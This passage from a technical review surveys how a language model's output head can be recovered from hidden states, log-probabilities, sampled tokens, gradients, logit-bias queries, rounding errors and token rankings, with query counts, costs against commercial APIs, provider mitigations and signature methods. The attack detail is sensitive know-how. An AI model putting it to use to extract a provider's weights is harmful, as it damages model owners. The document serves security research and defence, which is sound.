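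The model owner could send only the few highest probabilities. Each output would then provide equations only for the tokens in its list, and the data owner would recover a token's row once that token had appeared with the same reference token in d independent outputs. Recovering the rows for rare tokens might take a very long time.

### Hidden states with sampled tokens

While it collects training data, a PEMA customer gets each hidden state with a single predicted token and no probabilities. If the model owner samples that token from the model's distribution, estimating W is ordinary multinomial logistic regression, a standard statistical method for predicting which of several categories will occur. The hidden state is the predictor and the token is the category. The data owner looks for the matrix that makes the observed tokens most probable, by minimizing

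L(W) = −[log p(y_1 | h_1) + … + log p(y_n | h_n)]

where y_i is the token that came with h_i, and p comes from softmax(Wh_i). This is the usual training loss of a language model with everything below the head held fixed. *Multinomial Logistic Regression* (2023) defines the estimator in the same way and notes that standard software such as scikit-learn can compute it. The loss is convex, so an optimizer cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

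Statisticians routinely deal with the row offset. *Sparse estimation for case-control studies with multiple subtypes of cases* (2019) notes that the model determines its coefficient vectors only up to a constant, and that the usual remedy is to set one category's vector to zero. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues do something similar.

A sampled token carries far less information than a full list of probabilities. In the worked example, the probabilities at h = (1,0) are 0.366 for token A and 0.134 for token B, and the logarithm of their ratio is exactly 1. A data owner can compute this logarithm from one list of log-probabilities with no sampling error. With 1,000 samples instead, it would see A about 366 times and B about 134 times, and its estimate would typically be off by 0.1. Cutting that error to 0.01 would take 100,000 samples.

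The shortage is severe at realistic sizes. A token from OPT-1.3B's vocabulary of 50,272 carries at most 15.6 bits, so a million stored pairs carry at most 15.6 million bits about a head with 103 million entries, or 0.15 bits per entry. The data owner might estimate the rows of common tokens fairly well, but it would learn almost nothing about a token that never appears. The regression pushes such a token's logit toward minus infinity unless the data owner adds a penalty.

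If the model owner always returns the most probable token instead of sampling, the customer learns from each pair only that this token's logit is at least as large as all the others. Doubling every entry of W would satisfy the same inequalities, so the scale of the head stays unknown no matter how many pairs the customer collects. If the owner samples at an altered temperature, which divides the logits by a constant before softmax, the regression still recovers W, but divided by that constant.

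### A hosted head and its gradients

Even if the model owner keeps W and turns the customer's adapted hidden states into probabilities on its own server, the customer can extract W one column at a time if the server accepts any vector. Sending (1, 0, …, 0) returns the first column, sending (0, 1, 0, …, 0) returns the second, and so on. For OPT-1.3B, the whole head takes 2,048 requests. The customer recovers W exactly from raw logits, or up to the same unknown vector added to every row from log-probabilities. If the layer adds a bias, the customer can remove it by also sending a vector of zeros and subtracting that reply from the others.

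Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues describe this column-by-column reading as the basic idea behind earlier attacks on small networks. They could not use it on a language model because an ordinary user chooses the text but does not control the vector that reaches the last layer. With a hosted head, the user controls that vector.

Rejecting odd-looking vectors would not solve the problem, because any d independent vectors work. An honest PEMA customer sends h_pred = BAh. At each training step these vectors span only r dimensions, because B has r columns, but B changes between steps, so the requests will generally cover more directions as training goes on. Normalization on the server does not help much either, because RMSNorm stretches (1, 0, …, 0) to length √d, and the customer can divide the reply by √d.

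To train its add-on against a hosted head, the customer also needs the gradient for the vector it sent:

g = Wᵀ(p − y)

Here p is the list of probabilities, and y has a 1 for the correct token and zeros elsewhere. The gradient g is the average of the rows of W, weighted by the tokens' probabilities, minus the correct token's row. If the customer sends the same vector twice with different labels, the weighted average stays the same, so subtracting one gradient from the other leaves the difference between the rows for those two labels.

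In the worked example with h = (1,0), the weighted average row is (0.731, 0.5). The gradient is (−0.269, 0.5) when A is the correct token and (0.731, 0.5) when D is. Subtracting the first from the second gives (1,0), which is A's row minus D's row. Repeating this for all v labels gives the difference between every pair of rows. The rows themselves are known only up to a shared offset, because the entries of p − y add up to zero and so a vector added to every row cancels out of the gradient.

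An honest customer would not change labels on purpose, but if the server returns p as well as g, ordinary training data also gives linear equations for W, with p − y as their coefficients. The customer needs v − 1 equations whose coefficient vectors are linearly independent. In a study of training efficiency, Godey and Artzi found that the number of independent directions in the Pythia models' prediction errors approached v as they added text. Ordinary text may therefore provide nearly all the equations needed. Many of them would be weak, since fewer than 1,000 directions accounted for 70% of the error signal in Pythia-1B, and rounding would corrupt the weak ones first.

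The customer needs about d log-probability outputs of v numbers each, or about v gradients of d numbers each. Either way, the total is about vd numbers, which is the number of entries in the head.

### Gains, normalization type and capped scores

RMSNorm usually ends by multiplying each entry of the normalized vector by a learned gain. Least squares returns W if the owner sends hidden states from after this step, or W with each column multiplied by the corresponding gain if the owner sends them from before it. Both matrices give correct probabilities when used with the matching hidden states.

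A data owner who holds hidden states from after the step can also work out the gains. The squared entries of the normalized vector add up to d, so if γ_i is the gain of entry i, then

h_1²/γ_1² + … + h_d²/γ_d² = d

This equation is linear in the unknowns 1/γ_i², so d suitable hidden states determine the size of every gain but not its sign. The calculation assumes the layer adds no bias. It also ignores ε, a small constant that prevents division by zero and makes the vectors slightly shorter than √d.

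With log-probabilities alone, the gains merge into W and do not reduce the uncertainty about the leftover rotation. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proves that if the gains stay separate and distinguish the coordinates, the only rotations or reflections that preserve the model's form are reorderings of the coordinates and changes of sign, because any others would mix coordinates that have different gains. But multiplying the gains into the neighbouring matrices makes all rotations available again, and an observer who sees only outputs cannot tell whether anyone has done this. Sweeney's theorem describes the weights as stored, which the paper explicitly separates from the question of what outputs can identify.

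A model's outputs can reveal whether it uses LayerNorm or RMSNorm. LayerNorm removes one dimension by subtracting the mean of each hidden vector's entries, but the bias it adds usually hides this. Carlini and colleagues cancel the bias by subtracting one output from all the others. The resulting differences span one fewer dimension than the original outputs if the model uses LayerNorm, and the same number if it uses RMSNorm.

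Like Gemma 4, Gemma 2 caps its logits. *Gemma 2* (2024) gives the formula as 30 × tanh(z/30), which keeps every score between −30 and 30. A logit of 1 hardly changes, but 20 becomes 17.5 and 60 becomes 28.9, so the capped scores are no longer linear in h. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) shows how much this can matter in a related task, where a linear approximation is used to predict how far edits to the hidden state can move the output. The predictions were off by a median of 28% in Gemma 2, compared with 2.1% to 5.6% in models without a cap, and the cap explained most of the gap.

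Anyone who knows the formula for the cap can undo it exactly on raw scores. This is harder with log-probabilities, because the data owner has to add back the constant c before inverting the curve, and centring no longer removes c. The data owner must therefore solve for one unknown number per output, together with W. However, a row offset now changes the probabilities, so in principle the data owner can determine that offset from a capped model's log-probabilities, which is impossible with an ordinary model's log-probabilities.

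### What tying adds

In a tied model, every method that recovers W also recovers the input embedding E, even if the owner has sent neither matrix. Hidden states with log-probabilities determine E up to one unknown vector of d numbers added to every row. This offset matters more in a tied model because it changes every input to the first block. The difference between any two token vectors is still exact, and raw logits from a hosted head determine the offset too.

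Log-probabilities alone give a less useful copy of E. The unknown matrix G can stretch and skew the token vectors, so the distances between them carry little information. After an ellipsoid fit, the only remaining unknown is a rotation, which preserves distances and angles. However, the distances are still somewhat wrong because the fitted rows include the final gains and the input embedding does not. Tying does not help identify the rotation, because under Sweeney's rules a change of coordinates multiplies both matrices by the same factor, so a tied model stays tied.

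In an untied model, recovering the output head W does not determine the input embedding E, because E affects the logits z = Wh only through the hidden state h that the blocks compute.

A PEMA customer with a tied model therefore has both the input vectors and the output vectors for each prompt it has sent, except for any position vectors the model adds to the input.

### Why the layers below stay largely undetermined

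Khilar uses a second toy model to examine what the recovered hidden states reveal about the layer underneath. A matrix maps the eight numbers that describe each input to a 64-dimensional vector. A small network with 32 neurons processes this vector and adds its output back to it, and normalizing the sum gives the hidden state. The network's first matrix, W₁, has 32 rows and 64 columns, or 2,048 parameters.

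The vectors that reach W₁ occupy only 8 of the 64 dimensions. Changing how W₁ acts on the other 56 does not affect any output, because no input has a component in those directions. They account for 32 × 56 = 1,792 parameters, or 87.5% of the matrix. Khilar made a large change of this kind, and the logits stayed the same to about 14 decimal places. Adding two neurons that cancel each other also left every output unchanged, so the outputs do not determine the number of neurons.

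The hidden states revealed that the lower layer was narrow and nonlinear, but they did not reveal its weights. They lay on a curved surface with only about eight dimensions, yet they spanned 40, just as a circle is a one-dimensional curve that needs two dimensions to contain it. This mismatch exposed the narrow layer. The singular values alone suggested an ordinary layer of width 40.

The 87.5% follows from the toy model's dimensions (1 − 8/64). Inputs that filled all 64 dimensions would leave no parameters free in this way. GPT-2 Small's final hidden states cover 757 of 768 directions. If the inputs to a matrix inside a real model were spread as widely, only about 1.4% of that matrix would be free. Khilar's observer sees only the set of possible hidden states, while a PEMA customer knows which prompt produced each one. That knowledge would not expose the unused directions or the cancelling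 neurons, which don't affect the output for any prompt, but it could remove some of the other freedoms Khilar lists. Khilar leaves open whether a similar theorem holds for realistic architectures.

Even perfect knowledge of a real transformer's behaviour would not identify the exact weights its owner has stored, because different weights can produce the same output. In each attention unit, the query and key matrices affect the result only through their product. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) describes how one can multiply the first by any invertible matrix and make a compensating change to the second without altering the output. Reordering the units within a layer, along with their weights, also leaves the output unchanged.

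This protects the exact weights better than it protects the model. A copier does not need the owner's version of W₁ if another version gives the same outputs, and could set the 1,792 free parameters to any values. The more practical obstacle is having to solve through many nonlinear layers to find even one working set of lower weights. For that reason, Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their method past the last layer.

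### What each disclosure determines

The table assumes an ordinary model without score capping. The amounts are minimums that ignore rounding error, and "offset" means a common row offset.

| What the data owner obtains | What it can determine | What stays unknown | Amount needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The head itself | All of W | Nothing about W | One matrix |
| Hidden states alone | The width d, and the final gains if they are already applied | W | One for d, about d for the gains |
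| Full log-probabilities alone | The width d and most of W | An invertible d-by-d matrix, and the offset | Slightly more than d outputs |
| Full log-probabilities with an ellipsoid fit | W with the gains merged in | A rotation, and the offset | About d²/2 outputs, and computing time that grows as d⁶ |
| Hidden states and full log-probabilities | W | The offset | About d pairs |
| Hidden states and sampled tokens | An estimate of W, poor for rare tokens | The offset, and sampling error | Far more than d pairs |
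| A hosted head that returns logits | All of W | Nothing about W | d requests |
| A hosted head that returns log-probabilities | W | The offset | d requests |
| Gradients for one vector under every label | W | The offset | v gradients |

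## Experiments that recovered output heads from model responses

In 2021, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues tested the least-squares method on classifiers built on BERT, a public Google model that turns text into a vector. One task had two classes (positive or negative sentiment) and the other had three (how two sentences relate), so the private last layer had two or three rows, compared with tens of thousands in a language model's head.

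The attacker ran its own copy of BERT to get the hidden states, and the core of the attack took 20 lines of code. For a sentiment classifier built on an unchanged BERT with a width of 768, the attacker needed 769 queries to make a perfect copy, one for each dimension and one for the layer's bias. But classifiers built this way weren't very accurate. With the larger BERT, training only the last layer gave 75% accuracy on sentiment and 43% on the three-class task, compared with 91% and 83% when the owner fine-tuned the whole model.

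The attacker had only approximate hidden states for the better, fine-tuned classifiers. Its copies agreed with the originals on 83% of the sentiment examples but on only 44% of the three-class examples, where random guessing would be right about a third of the time. Fine-tuning would not protect the head from a PEMA customer, because the customer receives exact hidden states from whatever model the owner runs.

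The researchers also trained a copy of the whole classifier on the original's answers, then used the copy's hidden states to solve for the last layer. With a moderate number of queries, adding this second step produced a copy at least as accurate as training alone did in 17 of 18 cases, but it never improved accuracy by more than three percentage points.

When the attacker queried the fine-tuned sentiment classifier with 1,536 task sentences, the copy agreed with the original on 81% of other task sentences, compared with 63% when the attacker used random strings. Because ordinary sentences work better, a provider looking for strange queries would probably miss this attack.

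### Reading every logit through logit bias

Ordinary users of a commercial language model don't receive hidden states and rarely receive the full list of log-probabilities. In early 2024, OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens. Its logit bias setting let users raise or lower the logits of up to 300 chosen tokens by as much as 100, for example to stop a model from using certain words. Carlini and colleagues combined these two features to recover the logit of every token.

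Suppose R is the most likely next token and the attacker wants the logit of an unlikely token i. Adding a large bias B to token i lifts it into the top five, so the interface returns log-probabilities for both tokens. They share the same constant c, which cancels when the attacker subtracts one from the other:

z_i − z_R = log p_i − log p_R − B

Here p_i and p_R are the probabilities after the bias is added. For example, if the true logits are −5 for token i and 2 for R, a bias of 10 raises token i's logit to 5. The log-probabilities then differ by 3, and subtracting the bias gives the true difference, −7.

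R takes up one of the five places, so each request measures four other tokens. Measuring a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens therefore takes about 25,000 requests per prompt. After repeating this for slightly more than d prompts, the attacker can calculate the width and most of the head with a singular value decomposition. To find only the width, the attacker can measure slightly more than d tokens per prompt instead of all v.

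The researchers also collected several prompts' worth of scores with one request. They gave one token a larger bias than the other four, which made the model choose it repeatedly. Each repetition added to the context, so the interface returned a new set of scores.

Returning less information slows the attack but does not stop it. The table shows how much work it takes to measure one logit and how precise the result is.

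| What the interface returns | Requests per logit | Bits of precision |
|---|---|---|
| Top five log-probabilities | 0.25 | 23.0 |
| Top log-probability only, with a bias of 0 or −1 | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| Only the chosen token | 3.7 | 18.0 |

In the second case, lowering a token's logit by 1 makes the top token slightly more probable, and the size of the increase reveals the lowered token's probability. In the third case, the attacker raises a token's bias until the model chooses that token. The bias at which the choice changes equals the gap between that token's logit and the top logit. The method in the table runs this search for several tokens at once. By these figures, an attacker needs about 15 times as many requests when the log-probabilities are hidden.

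### Results on open and commercial models

Carlini and colleagues first tried the attack on six open models, where they could compare the results with the true weights. For these tests they assumed access to all the logits. Their estimate of the width was off by at most one for every model except GPT-2 Small.

To check a recovered head, the researchers found the d-by-d matrix that brought it closest to the true head, then measured the remaining error. For LLaMA-7B, the typical error per entry was 0.00008, about 250 times smaller than the error of a randomly initialized matrix. Fitting that matrix can't produce such a close match by itself, because it provides only 4,096 adjustable numbers for each column of the head, and each column has 32,000 entries.

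With OpenAI's permission, the researchers then attacked five commercial models that were available on January 1, 2024.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Typical error in the recovered head | Cost of recovering the head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | 0.0005 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | 0.0007 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | Not attempted | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | Not attempted | $2,000 (estimate) |
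| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | Not attempted | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish those of the two gpt-3.5-turbo models. The researchers did not try to recover these two models' heads because they wanted to keep the weights secure. The outputs of ada and babbage also showed that both models use LayerNorm.

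This is the strongest evidence that the attack works outside a laboratory, because the model owner could check the answers. The evidence that whole heads can be recovered covers only ada and babbage, two old and fairly small models that OpenAI has since withdrawn. Those heads are also known only up to multiplication by the unknown d-by-d matrix G.

Carlini and colleagues suggest, but did not try, one possible way to remove the mixing. Companies often store each weight in only 4 or 8 bits, which allows few possible values. There may be only one matrix that fits the outputs and contains only allowed values. Finding it is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case efficiently, but particular cases could be easier.

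### The estimate for gpt-3.5-turbo

Finlayson and colleagues (2024) independently developed nearly the same attack and used it on gpt-3.5-turbo. OpenAI's interface sometimes gave them different log-probabilities for the same request. They suspected that several copies of the model were running on different hardware, with slightly different rounding. An attacker who combined log-probabilities from different copies into one list would corrupt the list.

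To tell the copies apart, they left the two most likely tokens unbiased in every request. The gap between those tokens' log-probabilities does not depend on the bias given to other tokens, so it identified the copy that produced each response. This left room to measure only three tokens per request. They estimated that collecting enough full outputs from a model of width 4,096 would cost about $2,700 with four copies, compared with about $500 for an interface that always gave the same answer to the same request.

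The paper also shows that an attacker who has d independent full outputs needs only about d scores from each new output and can compute the rest with linear algebra. For a model of this size, that reduces the number of requests needed for each additional full output from about 25,000 to about 800.

In February 2024 the researchers collected nearly 6,000 outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo. The singular values had dropped exactly at the known width for open Pythia models, but for gpt-3.5-turbo they dropped somewhere between 4,600 and 4,650. The researchers still estimated a width of 4,096, because designers often choose powers of two and because errors raise the measured width rather than lower it. A corrupted output usually lies outside the d-dimensional subspace and adds a dimension, so 504 corrupted outputs could make a width of 4,096 look like 4,600.

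The second reason is sound, but the first is weak because widths are not always powers of two. OpenAI's babbage-002 has a width of 1,536, and Gemma 3 4B has a width of 2,560. The measurement supports only an upper limit of about 4,650, which is how Finlayson and colleagues (2025) use it in their later cost estimates. The suggestion that gpt-3.5-turbo used about 7 billion parameters at a time is weaker still, because it assumes both a width of 4,096 and the usual proportions for a model that wide.

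### Identifying a model from its outputs

Models with different output heads almost never share the subspace that contains their outputs, so a single full list of log-probabilities can show which model produced it, even if nobody knows the prompt. To test a candidate model, an investigator collects d of its outputs and tries to write the list as a linear combination of them. The fit is nearly exact for the right model and poor for others.

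Finlayson and colleagues (2024) took an output that Pythia-70M had produced partway through its training and checked which models it fitted. It fitted the version of the model saved at that step, but not the versions saved just before and after it or any of the similar models they tested.

A customer could use the same test to detect unannounced changes to a model. If the outputs change but the subspace stays the same, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained lower layers without changing the head. A changed subspace means that the head has changed, and a change confined to a few dimensions would suggest a LoRA update, although the researchers leave an efficient test for this to future work. They also suggest using the subspace to catch companies that sell an open model in violation of its license. A match would be strong evidence, but a company could avoid one by fine-tuning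 the head slightly.

This kind of signature is easy to forge, because anyone who has collected d outputs can combine them into new lists that lie in the right subspace. Finlayson and colleagues (2025) therefore proposed a stricter signature, the ellipsoid that the final normalization produces within that subspace. They tested it on Olmo 2 7B, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 8B and gpt-oss. Before each comparison, they adjusted one model's outputs to lie in the other model's subspace, so that only the ellipsoid could distinguish the two. The model that had produced the outputs was always the closest match by several orders of magnitude, even when the alternative was a slightly earlier version of Olmo 2.

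The only known way to forge the ellipsoid signature without the weights is to work out the ellipsoid first. Besides computing time, this requires buying a very large number of outputs. At OpenAI's September 2025 prices, these would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002, $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo and over $16 million for a 70-billion-parameter model priced like GPT-4 Turbo.

The researchers suggest that providers could give their ellipsoids to a trusted third party. If a user claimed that a model had produced a harmful answer and the provider denied it, the third party could check the answer's log-probabilities against the ellipsoid. But anyone who can check an output this way can also make one that passes. A PEMA customer has the head and can work out the final gains from the hidden states, so it can produce any number of passing outputs. A model owner that gives a customer its head can therefore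 no longer use this signature to prove whether an output is its own in a dispute with that customer.

### Recovering a head from rankings

Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) show in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* that a provider can reveal an approximate output head even if it returns only the order of tokens by probability and keeps the probabilities secret.

If two tokens have similar rows in W, their logits tend to rise and fall together from one prompt to the next, and so do their ranks. The attacker therefore replaces each token's logit with its rank, centres the ranks and applies the same singular value decomposition as before. The mathematical justification assumes that the hidden states follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution and that every token's logit varies by about the same amount. When the researchers checked, the logits of most tokens did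 vary by about the same amount, but the hidden states were only roughly Gaussian.

The attack still worked on Pythia-70M with hidden states from real text. The singular values dropped sharply after the 512th, which revealed the width. The recovered head improved as the attacker collected more rankings, but it remained much less accurate than one recovered from logits. Even under ideal conditions, the trend suggested that a near-exact copy would need an exponentially growing number of rankings, if it was possible at all.

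Token rankings can also distinguish an output head from one that is almost identical. A head with fewer columns than rows can produce only some of the possible token orders. In a small example with seven tokens and a width of 3, a head could produce 352 of the 5,040 possible orders, and the fraction is close to zero for a real vocabulary. An investigator can use linear programming to check whether any hidden state would make a given head produce a given ranking. Researchers collected 100 full rankings from Pythia-70M and then trained it for one more step, which changed no weight by more than about 0.0001. The updated model could not have produced any of those rankings.

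Forging this signature would mean building a head that allows the same rankings as the original. Finlayson and colleagues (2026) prove that this is at least as hard as any problem in the class NP. In a small trial with a 128-by-64 matrix, their attempts to fit a new matrix generally failed beyond 50 rankings. The proof covers the worst case, so some real heads may not be hard to forge. It also does not apply to approximate theft, because a head can be close to the original and still allow different rankings.

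A provider can use this gap by returning only the top k tokens, in order. In half of the tests, about 370 tokens were enough to distinguish Pythia-70M from a sibling trained on slightly different data. An attacker needed roughly 16,000 tokens per ranking to recover a head closer to the true one than the sibling's. Any k between those numbers would allow users to identify the model without allowing an attacker to recover a head that close. The researchers suggest setting k equal to the model's width, which is 512 for Pythia-70M, and they found a similar result for Olmo 3 8B at 4,096. Setting k to the width would reveal the width, so a provider that wants to hide it would need to choose another value in the range.

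These results weaken the case for one of the changes Carlini and colleagues proposed, which was to replace logit bias with a list of banned tokens. A user can find the full ranking of tokens by repeatedly requesting the top token and then banning it. This takes one request per token, so ranking 50,000 tokens would be slow. A ban list blocks the original attack but allows the approximate one, unless the provider also limits the list's length.

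### Recovering the missing offset from rounding errors

In exact arithmetic, neither probabilities nor chosen tokens can reveal an offset added equally to every row of the output head. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) shows that rounding on real computers can reveal it. In the standard 32-bit floating-point format, the gap between neighbouring numbers doubles at every power of two, for example from about 0.0000019 just below 32 to about 0.0000038 just above it.

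Suppose two tokens have logits of 30 and 28. In a second model their logits are 29.875 and 27.875, so the difference and the probabilities are the same. The user adds 2 to the first token's logit and about 4.0000014 to the second's. In exact arithmetic, the second token's logit would then be higher by 0.0000014 in both models.

In the first model, the sums are 32 and 32.0000014. The excess is less than half the gap between neighbouring numbers the computer can store, so the computer rounds it away and the tokens tie. In the second model, the sums are 31.875 and 31.8750014. The storable numbers are closer together just below 32, so the computer rounds the second sum up and the second token wins. If the software settles ties in favour of the first token, the user can distinguish the two models by the chosen token alone.

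An attacker can find the exact logits of two tokens in at most 52 requests by repeating this kind of comparison. The attacker must already know roughly what range the logits are in, and the service must always choose the top token and repeat its calculation exactly. The attacker can measure the differences between logits in the usual way, so it can calculate all the other logits from one exact logit.

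Chen and Gong tested the method on Qwen3-0.6B through vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp, three widely used programs for running language models. It found the correct logits for all 128 prompts with each program. It used an average of about 119 requests per prompt, including the extra requests to search two possible ranges and check the answer.

They then recovered the whole 512-by-64 head of TinyStories-260K, a 260,000-parameter model, using only chosen tokens. As in the earlier attacks, an unknown d-by-d matrix remained. In three trials, the error after alignment was at most four millionths of the head's overall size. The typical error per entry was about 0.000001 or less with the offset included and 0.189 without it.

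Each trial took between 1.4 million and 2.7 million token choices, almost all of them to measure ordinary differences between logits. The most efficient trials used about 27 of these choices per prompt for each vocabulary token. At that rate, recovering OPT-1.3B's head would take about 2.8 billion choices. The best token-only method from Carlini and colleagues would reduce this to about 380 million, which is still a lot for a fairly small model.

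The offset is mainly worth recovering from a tied model. If the model's owner withheld the output head but gave a PEMA customer access to hidden states and logit bias, the customer might be able to recover the tied matrix completely.

Chen and Gong attacked only servers they ran themselves. A busy commercial service could be harder to attack because it processes requests in groups of varying size, which can change the rounding. In Chen and Gong's tests, the attack still worked when the group size was fixed, but changing the size altered the last digits of 15 out of 16 recovered pairs of logits.

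Their fix is to subtract the largest logit from every logit before adding any bias. Both models in the example then start from 0 and −2, so a user can't distinguish them by adding biases. In tests designed to expose the leak, this removed all 2,578 differences in the chosen tokens, while subtracting after the bias removed none. It also left the chosen token unchanged in 9,216 trials with random biases, though it sometimes changed the choice when the researchers deliberately made two tokens nearly tie. The fix hides only the offset, so a user can still measure the differences between logits and recover the rest of the head.

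### How providers changed their interfaces

Until OpenAI removed the feature in 2023, users could request log-probabilities for every position in a prompt, which would have made the attack much cheaper. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues privately warned the companies they knew to be vulnerable, including OpenAI and Google, whose GPT-4 and PaLM-2 interfaces allowed the attack. Both companies changed their interfaces to block it or make it more expensive before the researchers published their results.

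The researchers had suggested removing logit bias, or refusing requests that use logit bias and log-probabilities together. The second option keeps both features available but still allows the slower token-only attack. Finlayson and colleagues (2024) thought OpenAI was relying on this slowness. They warned that it gives less protection over time, because once someone publishes a model's output subspace, everyone else can use the shortcut.

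Access to log-probabilities seems to have become less common since then. Finlayson and colleagues (2025) described OpenAI as the only major commercial provider that still allowed it, and only for a few models and through workarounds. By June 2026, Finlayson and colleagues (2026) were calling such access "increasingly rare". Logit bias is still in use. Chen and Gong cite documentation for it, as of October 2026, from OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models, and all three serving programs they tested accept it. None of these papers lists each provider's current settings, so it is unclear how many commercial models remain open to the original attack.

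Carlini and colleagues wrote that there appeared to be "no immediate practical consequences" of learning a model's output head. They left open whether such attacks are a greater threat than training a new model on the original's answers. Finlayson and colleagues (2024) went further and argued that providers did not need to change their interfaces, because customers gain more from being able to check a model than the provider loses.

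Some later accounts exaggerate how serious the attack was. In *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) list it among methods for copying a model's abilities, although it recovered only one layer. They also say that recovering all the weights of a model with billions of parameters is still impractical.

OpenAI and Google were more cautious. They gave up useful features to protect the head, and OpenAI did not want even the width of gpt-3.5-turbo published. Both companies evidently saw a reason to protect even an imperfect copy of the matrix that PEMA gives to every customer. This doesn't prove that a leaked head is dangerous, since a company may want to hide a model's size from competitors or guard against attacks that nobody has invented yet.

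## What released heads and tokenizers show about training data and origin

The rows of a company's output head also carry traces of the model's training text, and sometimes of an older model that the company started from. The tokenizer carries traces of the text the company used to build the vocabulary, which may differ from the training text.

What a data owner can learn from a head depends on how accurate its copy is. A PEMA customer has the exact matrix W, while a copy reconstructed from log-probabilities alone differs from W by the unknown matrix G (or by a rotation, after an ellipsoid fit) and a row offset.

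### Token frequencies in the head

A model has to give common tokens high scores more often than rare ones, so training builds token frequency into the output head W. In *The Direction of Ignorance*, Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026) found that a single direction holds most of this information. For some vector u of d numbers, softmax(Wu) is close to the overall token frequencies in the training text. If the hidden state were u, the model would ignore the context and give each token a probability of about its overall frequency.

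Finding u requires token counts. Most developers don't publish their training data, so the researchers counted tokens in the Pile, a large public collection of text. They kept the most frequent 70% of each vocabulary, took the logarithm of each token's frequency, and centred both the logarithms and the rows of W (giving W_c). They then used least squares to find the u for which W_c u best matched the centred log-frequencies. The calculation doesn't require running the model.

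Across 14 models, the fit explained between 75% (Pythia-410M) and 92% (Llama 3.1 405B) of the variation in log-frequency. Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 ranged from 77% to 83%. Some of this is due to chance, because a fit with d adjustable numbers explains about d/n of the variation among n tokens even if the matrix is random. That comes to 2% for Llama 3.2 1B and 18% for the much wider 405B model. The rest comes from training. In the Pythia models, the mismatch between the fitted and counted frequencies fell tenfold within a few hundred training steps.

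A customer can learn less from this than it might seem, because finding u requires the frequencies the customer wants to learn. The customer would have to start from a public collection, as the researchers did, and look for tokens for which the head implies a much higher frequency than the collection shows. A cluster of medical terms, for example, might indicate medical training data. Liu and colleagues did not test this, and ordinary errors in the fit could produce similar gaps. Pythia's fits were among the weakest, even though the researchers counted tokens from the Pile, the collection its developers trained it on. One reason may be that they counted only about 3 million tokens for Pythia, compared with about 200 million for Llama.

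*Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings* (2026) relies on the same substitution. It combines the head with word frequencies from open collections to work out the hidden state of an "average" token.

The regression works equally well on an imperfect copy of the head. If the customer has WG instead of W, where G is an invertible matrix, least squares returns G⁻¹u instead of u, and the fitted log-frequencies are the same. Centring removes the row offset. A customer who has only log-probabilities can therefore learn as much about token frequency as one who has the head.

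Other traces of frequency are more fragile. *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings* (2024) found that only a few of the head's dimensions correlate strongly with the model's average output probabilities. A rotation would spread that signal over all the dimensions. Lopardo and colleagues plotted the length of each token's row in OLMo-1B against the token's frequency in English text. In both the tied matrix and the untied output head, row length rose with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences, then fell for the most common tokens. Rows of the untied input embedding stayed close to their starting lengths. A customer can measure row lengths without any outside text, but one length can correspond to two frequencies. A rotation preserves row lengths, but G or a row offset would change them.

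### Barely trained tokens

Companies usually train the tokenizer before the model, and often on different text, so some tokens in the vocabulary may hardly ever occur in the model's training data. A well-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", a token in GPT-2's tokenizer that some later models cannot repeat. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, developed a way to find such tokens from a model's weights.

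Their method for the output head relies on the fact that every step of softmax training lowers the score of a token that is never the right answer, and moves the rows of all such tokens in much the same direction. They start with a few tokens that almost certainly never occurred, such as placeholders or bytes that valid text cannot contain. They average those tokens' rows and rank every other token by the cosine distance between its row and the average. For untied models they prefer a simpler measure, the length of the token's input row, which often shrinks toward zero if the token never occurs. A PEMA customer with an untied model would have to use the output-head method, because the customer does not have the input embedding.

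The researchers then tested the top 2% of candidates by prompting the model to repeat each token. They counted a token as confirmed if the model never gave it a probability above 1%.

| Model | Where its tokenizer came from | Tokens tested | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Its own | 999 | 67 |
| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2 | 999 | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | Its own, trained on the model's data | 993 | 10 |
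| OLMo 1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX | 993 | 178 |
| Llama 3 8B | OpenAI's, extended | 2,540 | 556 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | OpenAI's, extended | 2,966 | 2,450 |
| Gemma 2B | Google's own | 5,117 | 3,161 |
| Gemma 7B | Google's own | 5,117 | 800 |

Models that borrowed a tokenizer tend to have more barely trained tokens, and GPT-NeoX, whose tokenizer and model were trained on the same data, has very few. A customer could use a long list of such tokens as a hint that the tokenizer came from elsewhere. It would only be a hint, because Gemma 2B has four times as many as Gemma 7B even though they share a vocabulary.

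The best evidence that these measures reflect the real training data comes from OLMo, whose developers gave the researchers its token counts. All the measures, including those based on the output head, correlated strongly with token frequency across ten orders of magnitude. When the researchers tested nearly the whole vocabulary, they confirmed 191 tokens, 175 of which had been in the top 2%.

Barely trained tokens can also show how a company prepares its text. In GPT-2, the tab and carriage-return characters appear untrained, which suggests that OpenAI removed or converted them before training. StableLM2's developers reused a tokenizer that has tokens for multi-digit numbers, but those tokens are untrained because the developers split every number into single digits.

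Cosine distances depend on the angles between rows, so the method works on a rotated head but not reliably on one multiplied by G. A row offset also changes the angles. However, nearly identical rows usually stay close after both changes, so a customer with an imperfect copy might still see the untrained tokens as a tight cluster. Land and Bartolo did not test their method on reconstructed heads.

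### The gpt-oss embeddings

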